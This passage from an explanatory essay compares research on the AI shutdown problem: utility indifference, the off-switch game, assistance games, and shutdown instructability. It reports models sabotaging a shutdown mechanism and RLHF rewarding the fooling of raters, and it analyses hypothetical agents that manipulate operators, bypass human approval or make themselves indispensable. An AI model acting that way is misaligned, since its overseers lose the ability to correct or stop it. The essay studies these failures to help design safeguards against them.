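Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI told to "maximize staples if snow is purple, else paperclips". The AI should look at some snow and then make paperclips forever. He said nobody knew how to give an AI this instruction.

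Russell objected that this was true only of systems based on deep learning. He said future systems might combine deep learning with meththat people can program more directly, either because these work better or because designers want the control. He pointed to AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go. It uses a neural network but chooses its moves by searching through possible continuations, as older game-playing programs did.

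Yudkowsky granted that researchers can train such systems to pursue simple goals in artificial worlds, but identified two obstacles to going further. First, nobody knows whether the system would keep the same goal if this kind of training produced a general intelligence, which might build other AIs. Second, the goal has to concern either the system's own sense data or an environment that its programmers fully understand. Programmers can reward a system for what a webcam shows, but they don't know how to give it a goal about the paperclips in front of the webcam.

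Rohin Shah thinks highly of assistance games as a framework but gives a related reason for not working on them. In his view, large-scale deep learning is a search for a program that performs well in training, and the intelligence is in the program it finds. To be safe in the way the Berkeley researchers intended, that program would have to be unsure what people want and learn from their behaviour. But training constrains only what the program does on the training examples. Many programs would behave the same way on those examples, and only some of them reason like the robot in an assistance game. Shah would be more enthusiastic if general AI seemed likely to come from explicit planning or search.

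Today's chatbots are therefore not designed to fit either model. Developers commonly refine them by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate responses and training makes highly rated responses more likely. *AssistanceZero* points out that this does not encourage a chatbot to stay uncertain about a user's goals, and can reward it for fooling its raters. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), from Palisade Research, reported that several leading language models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when told not to interfere. This resembles the coffee robot's behaviour, but by Shah's argument many different learned programs could produce it.

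### Training assistants to be uncertain

Some researchers have tried to build assistants that are uncertain about what a person wants. *AssistanceZero*, whose authors include Russell and Dragan, trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan of the house, so the assistant has to infer which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses it shows from what the person builds and breaks.

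A standard reinforcement-learning method failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers then extended AlphaZero by training one network to make several predictions, including which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

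They compared it with an assistant that they had trained to imitate an expert human helper:

| | No assistant | Imitation-trained assistant | *AssistanceZero* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building actions by a simulated person | 245 | 241 | 179 |
| Share of the house built by the assistant | none | 3% | 26% |
| Helpfulness as rated by real people, out of 5 | not applicable | 1.7 | 3.1 |

Real people rated an expert human helper 4.0. They were particularly impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. For example, when it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the rest.

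The experiment shows that designers can train a network to represent uncertainty about a very large number of goals, but it does less to answer Yudkowsky and Shah. The researchers knew the rules of the Minecraft world completely and could score any building against the plan, so they avoided Yudkowsky's problem of making a goal refer to things in the outside world. In another test, the assistant did just as well when the researchers turned off the search and let the trained network choose its actions directly, so a developer could deploy a program whose reasoning nobody had designed, as Shah feared. The assistant could only move, place blocks, break blocks or do nothing, so the experiment didn't test how it would treat an off switch.

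*AssistanceZero* also proposes training language models this way. A hidden description of a task would serve as the goal, one model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies an assistance game to language models without further training. Its program, REVOIR, has a language model list what the user might mean and rate how well each possibility fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, estimates how much each answer would improve the result, and asks a question only if the expected improvement is worth the user's effort.

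REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the user's hidden preferences on a set of simulated household tasks. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask fewer questions when Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had them reason for longer. They seemed to use the extra reasoning to improve their answers instead of checking whether they had understood the request.

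REVOIR decides when to ask using a rule that people wrote, so its uncertainty doesn't depend on what a network learned. The language model still supplies the possible meanings, the estimates and the imagined user, and can get any of them wrong. In another experiment, on ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked less when users could easily correct its answers afterwards. That is sensible for an answer someone can revise, but not for an irreversible action. The users in these experiments were language models, and none tried to switch the assistant off.

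In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained coding assistants to increase a person's *empowerment*, the person's ability to bring about the changes they want, without trying to infer a goal. In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time, and it made 38 per cent fewer suggestions. The assistant's reason for leaving decisions to people doesn't depend on uncertainty about their goals, so learning more about those goals would not remove it in the way Yudkowsky described.

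## Whether the two papers address the same problem

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called the off-switch game an "alternative formulation" of the shutdown problem. If it is, a robot that plays the game well should meet most of the requirements that Soares and colleagues set in 2015.

### The off-switch game against the 2015 requirements

The table covers the five desiderata and two parts of the wider definition of corrigibility that the desiderata mostly leave out. R is the robot and H is the human.

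| Requirement | In the off-switch game | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shut down after a press | Assumed | The rules switch R off once H presses |
| 2. No incentive to prevent a press | Met under conditions | R defers if it is unsure and H is a good enough judge |
| 3. No incentive to cause a press | Partly met | R prefers asking to switching itself off under the same conditions, but has no way to influence H |
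| 4. Build only successor agents that obey | Not modelled | R cannot build anything |
| 5. Otherwise maximise U_N | Replaced | R maximises H's own utility, and there is no U_N |
| Do not manipulate or deceive | Not modelled | R cannot misdescribe its plan |
| Repair the switch | Not modelled | The switch always works unless R bypasses it |

Assuming obedience after a press does little harm here. If R could still choose what to do after H pressed the switch, it would obey when the actions H stops are bad on average, that is, when E[U | press] is negative. Deferring is better than acting under the same condition, because the expected gain from deferring, E[−(1 − π(U))U], is positive exactly when E[U | press] is negative. A robot with a reason to ask H before acting would therefore also have a reason to accept the answer. Neth's confident assistant, which would book the hotel even after Alice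 said no, had no reason to defer to her in the first place.

The off-switch game has no successor agents, but its reasoning extends to the construction machines in the 2015 example. Making those machines stop when the button is pressed lowers the project's value by 0.01, while the loss if they keep running after a press is 1,000. A robot that maximises the human's utility has no correction term to cancel that loss, so it would make the machines stoppable if it thought the chance of a press was above about 1 in 100,000. It would not do so if it had come to think a press was less likely than that, or if its prior excluded whatever might lead someone to press.

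Each assistant would give up as much to mend a broken switch as to keep a working one. The hotel assistant would give up anything less than 8, and the assistant that is already 90 per cent sure she wants the hotel would give up at most 0.5. Both do better than an indifferent agent, which would give up nothing.

Manipulation is a more serious gap. Carey and Everitt describe an operator who wants one of three actions and reports which one. The robot can first manipulate the operator so that every report shifts by one place, and someone who wants the first action asks for the second. A robot that knows about the shift can undo it, and in this example it expects to do better by manipulating the operator and decoding the report than by obeying. But if the manipulation doesn't work as the robot expects, the robot decodes the report wrongly and the expected utility is −2/3. Leaving the operator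 alone and obeying would have given 2/3 in either case.

In their review of earlier work, Carey and Everitt say that assistance-game robots satisfy all of the 2015 criteria in some toy problems, and cite "The Off-Switch Game". That is too generous. In the game, R never builds a disobedient successor, deceives H or neglects a broken switch, but only because it has no opportunity to.

### The case for one problem and the case for two

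There is still a good argument that the two papers address the same problem. In both, an agent that maximises expected utility can interfere with its off switch, and the researchers try to remove its reason for doing so by changing what it maximises. Both groups want the agent to remain useful, so an agent that always switches itself off doesn't count as a solution. Neither group wants to control the agent by giving it false beliefs about the switch, or by listing and penalising everything it might do wrong.

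In a 2018 survey of research on the safety of general AI, Tom Everitt, Gary Lea and Marcus Hutter treated the two papers as responses to the same problem, the tendency of goal-directed agents to preserve themselves. They described three ways to counter it, which they called indifference, ignorance and uncertainty. MIRI's 2015 paper uses indifference, and Berkeley's 2017 paper uses uncertainty. An ignorant agent behaves as if it were certain not to be shut down. Some standard learning algorithms already do this, because they evaluate each action as if the agent will be free to act optimally afterwards.

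Armstrong had shown that ignorance and indifference are equivalent in a certain sense, so the list is close to a choice between the 2015 approach and the 2017 one. The survey also noted that Milli and colleagues considered it desirable for an uncertain robot to ignore a mistaken person's order, while Carey considered it a flaw.

That disagreement is the best evidence that there are two problems. Soares and colleagues wanted a button that works even when the agent's goal is wrong. Their proof that an indifferent agent shuts down when it sees a press holds for any U_N, however bad. In the off-switch game, R's goal is right from the start because it is H's own utility function, which R only has to learn.

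The two approaches differ in the example of the hotel with the builders, where a stay would be worth −30 to Alice but the assistant is sure it is worth between 5 and 60. An indifferent assistant with this mistake in its U_N still shuts down when she presses the switch. An assistant that relies on uncertainty, and allows for some human error, books the hotel without giving her the chance to press it. The off-switch game therefore assumes that the robot's goal and prior are good enough to trust, an assumption the 2015 researchers were trying to do without.

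In an online discussion of his paper *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Koen Holtman distinguished two kinds of corrigibility. He called the kind in MIRI's 2015 paper *button-corrigibility*. Its main concern is that an agent will manipulate people to protect its score, and the remedy is a special act, such as pressing a button, that changes the agent's utility function. He used *preference-learner-corrigibility* for agents that learn what people want and accept feedback that overrules earlier instructions. The main concern with these agents is that the learning process will drift disastrously far from human values. Holtman's example was work by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, but the off-switch game also fits the description.

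Holtman had often read papers that cited Soares and colleagues to introduce corrigibility but turned out to be about learning preferences. To show how the two concerns differ, Holtman imagined an agent that is very good at modelling human preferences. The agent might conclude that an accurate model would be much easier to build and maintain if everyone were addicted to some extreme drug. A working shutdown button might stop the agent from acting on that conclusion, but better preference learning would not.

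Holtman considered the two kinds independent and complementary, and wanted an agent to have both. The distinction is sound, but the two may not be fully independent. As Holtman pointed out, an indifferent agent that notices people planning to press its button has no reason to find out why, unless U_N supplies one. R defers only because knowing why is useful to it. Adding a correction term to a robot like R would keep the button working despite some errors in the robot's beliefs, but would also weaken the robot's reason to learn from the person pressing it.

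### Following instructions and knowing what people want

Carey and Everitt put both approaches into one mathematical model to compare them. The agent makes a decision, the human either requests a shutdown or doesn't, and the agent makes a second decision. It then shuts down or keeps running. The decision to obey and the shutdown are separate events, because an agent may decide to obey and still fail to shut down if subagents it built earlier keep running.

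Their running example is a chatbot whose developers trained it to keep people talking for as long as possible. It can steer the conversation to keep the user from asking to stop, or open a new window when the user asks to stop.

They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** if the human requested a shutdown, the agent and all its subagents would certainly shut down.
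- **Vigilance:** the agent makes sure that the human requests a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, carrying on would be worse for her than shutting down. She may also request one unnecessarily.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down would, on average, leave her no worse off than a neutral outcome, which has a utility of 0.

The last condition stops an agent from making itself indispensable. For example, a hotel assistant might cancel Alice's existing reservation before asking about a new one. She could still switch the assistant off, but she would then have nowhere to stay.

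An agent that meets all three conditions never lowers the human's expected utility below 0. Whenever carrying on would be worse than shutting down, a vigilant human asks the agent to stop, and an obedient agent stops. The agent therefore carries on only when that is at least as good as shutting down, so the expected result is at least as good as always shutting down. Caution ensures that always shutting down has an expected utility of 0 or more.

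A *shutdown aligned* agent shuts down whenever the human's information implies that it should, whether or not the human asks. Every shutdown instructable agent is shutdown aligned, but a shutdown aligned agent can be disobedient. Suppose the chatbot manipulates its user into requesting the opposite of what he wants, then does the opposite of what he requests. It shuts down exactly when he would want it to. But if his values change so that he cares only about the chatbot obeying him, he gets a utility of −1, whereas he would have got 0 if it had shut down.

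Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance are exactly what an agent needs to avoid such failures. An agent with both remains at least as good as shutdown however a person's values and behaviour change, as long as the person stays vigilant. They present shutdown instructability as a variant of the 2015 idea of corrigibility, and say that the assistance-game approach aims at shutdown alignment.

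An assistant that defers to a faultless Alice in the off-switch game is fully shutdown instructable by these definitions. However, most of this follows from the rules of the game, under which the switch always works, Alice always presses it when she should, and shutdown is worth 0. The 2017 paper derives only the assistant's decision to defer.

The two standards give different results when the human makes mistakes. If Alice rejects every hotel, she is perfectly vigilant, because she never lets a bad booking through, so a shutdown instructable assistant must obey her. In the off-switch game, her mistaken rejections weaken the assistant's incentive to defer. It expects 0 from asking her and 10 from booking outright, so it bypasses her. If she instead approves every hotel, the assistant has no reason to bypass her, but she is no longer vigilant, and her mistaken approvals weaken her control.

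#### What each method has to assume

Carey and Everitt also prove that a utility-indifferent agent can be *weakly* shutdown instructable, which means that it obeys the requests it actually receives but might disobey one that it had ruled out. The proof requires a large enough penalty for failing to shut down, and four conditions:

1. The first actions that best serve U_N when nobody requests a shutdown leave the human vigilant.
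2. Those actions also leave the agent some way to obey later.
3. Whatever the agent does, a request and the absence of one both remain possible.
4. Shutting down is always worth at least 0 to the human on average.

The first condition excludes harmful manipulation by assumption, and the second excludes machines that don't stop. In a counterexample to the first condition, an agent does better at its ordinary task by manipulating its operator, who may then fail to request a shutdown when one is needed. The indifferent agent obeys every request but still manipulates the operator. The operator's expected utility is −1/4, so leaving the agent off would have been better. Causal indifference, which fixed the 2015 paper's two failures, also leads the agent to manipulate the operator here.

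For an assistance-game agent to be shutdown aligned, Carey and Everitt give four different conditions:

1. By the time it decides whether to shut down, it knows the human's values from what it has observed.
2. Its decision determines whether it shuts down.
3. The human never requests a shutdown when carrying on would be better.
4. The agent knows everything the human has observed.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary for shutdown alignment. They describe a robot quite unlike R, which defers because it doesn't yet know what H wants. A robot that knows the human's values is closer to the fully updated robot that Yudkowsky warned about. If it has learned the right values, it shuts down because it has worked out for itself that it should.

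To show that a shutdown aligned agent is also weakly shutdown instructable, Carey and Everitt must also assume that the agent is still uncertain whether shutdown would be better. It is hard for an agent to be uncertain about this if it already knows the human's values and everything she has seen. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their assumptions hold only in restricted circumstances.

Carey and Everitt then propose an algorithm that maximises reward subject to constraints of obedience, vigilance and caution. It is guaranteed to produce a shutdown instructable agent if one is possible. But the definitions of vigilance and caution refer to the human's true utility function, and designers who had that could build an agent to maximise it. They therefore suggest approximations. AI advisers might debate a plan's merits to keep the human vigilant, and penalties for large or irreversible effects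 might encourage caution.

### A request to stop as evidence

Thorstad narrows the 2015 requirement, then uses the 2017 approach to argue that it may be easier to meet than many people think. Thorstad starts from Thornley's shorter version of the desiderata, which leaves out successor agents. Thorstad then replaces the button with any kind of shutdown request, drops the ban on causing such a request, and applies the requirement only in specified circumstances.

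Thorstad's paper concerns circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. A self-driving car that ignores a toddler would not violate this version of the requirement, because stopping the car would not prevent such a catastrophe. But the agent has to behave differently in these circumstances, and it may fail to recognise them if its beliefs are mistaken.

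Thorstad responds that Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. His example is a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but when its owner says to drop it, the dog would rather drop it.

A request to shut down is evidence, so it might change a machine's preference in the same way. Suppose a machine estimates that carrying on has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe worth −1,000 and is otherwise worth 10. Carrying on is then worth about 9 on average, compared with 0 for shutting down. Suppose people would ask the machine to stop in 90 per cent of the cases that lead to catastrophe and 1 per cent of the others. If they do ask, the chance of catastrophe rises to about 8 per cent and the average value of carrying on falls to about −73, so the machine should shut down.

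Thorstad credits this reasoning to the assistance-game papers. It works even if, as Thornley assumes, the agent doesn't intrinsically care whether it has tampered with its button. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes has a further reason to comply, because it would rate a history in which it ignored a request as worse than one in which it complied.

The calculation works because the agent counts a human catastrophe as a loss, which the chess robot does not. If carrying on wins the robot 10 games whether or not people survive, their request may alert it to the catastrophe without giving it a reason to stop. Thorstad answers that anyone who expects this has to defend the assumption that agents will be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them. A dog that sometimes disobeys its owner will not eat him, so it is not enough to show that agents will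 sometimes fail to do what people want.

This is a reasonable demand of someone who claims catastrophe is likely. It is less useful to someone designing a safeguard, because a wrong goal can be worth guarding against even if nobody has shown it is likely.

Thorstad also warns that designers may sacrifice too much usefulness to meet an unnecessarily strict requirement. One group of researchers trained agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, so that they would have no reason to resist shutdown. In one simple game, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button to collect more coins. An agent trained to have no preference chooses at random between the short and long runs, however many extra coins the long run offers.

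### Rewarding a robot for waiting

Nayebi combines the two papers more directly by restating the 2015 desiderata inside Garber and colleagues' version of the off-switch game. The robot has five reward functions. In order of priority, they reward waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects and doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for acting without approval.

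The robot therefore waits because it is rewarded for waiting, whether or not it has anything to learn. Neth's confident hotel assistant bypassed Alice because it expected to gain 0.3 from it. If it also received 100 for waiting and lost 100 for booking without approval, it would wait, even for a toddler's approval. Nayebi's proof covers people who make mistakes and any division of information between them and the robot, including cases where the robot in Garber and colleagues' game did better by acting alone.

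This makes the robot's behaviour closer to what the 2015 paper required, although the game comes from the 2017 line of work. But Nayebi assumes some of the requirements instead of deriving them. As in the original game, the rules guarantee that the robot switches off if either player decides to switch it off. Nayebi also meets the requirement on successor agents by stipulating that any agent the robot creates inherits the same five reward functions.

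Nayebi explains that this stipulation matters because, if someone could tamper with the robot or its successors, no procedure could determine for every agent and environment whether the agent would ever violate the requirements. Such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program will ever finish, and that is known to be impossible. Checking an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps is still feasible.

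The reward meant to keep the switch usable also discourages repairing it, because it penalises any change in the probability that the switch works. If the robot thinks a damaged switch has a 50 per cent chance of working, repairing it fully incurs the same penalty as destroying it, since both change that probability by 50 percentage points. The five desiderata don't mention repair, but the 2015 definition of corrigibility does.

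The guarantee that the robot benefits people depends on Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution. Nayebi shows that without these conditions a corrigible robot can do harm, since it may wait for approval from someone who approves a bad plan.

Nayebi also claims that the guarantees survive small errors when a robot learns its reward functions from data and acts over many steps. But the theorem's printed conditions are very restrictive. They require one safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a sum of weights, where the discount factor γ is the value of a reward one step from now relative to the same reward today. That sum is greater than 4α₄, where α₄ is the weight on avoiding side effects, while the margin is always smaller than α₄. The requirement can therefore be met only if γ is below 1/9, so the robot must give very little weight to anything beyond its next step.

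The bound on benefit to people is stricter still. It requires the task to be worth at least B to the human at every step, where B is the most the task can ever be worth. Even then, the formula allows no error in what the robot has learned.
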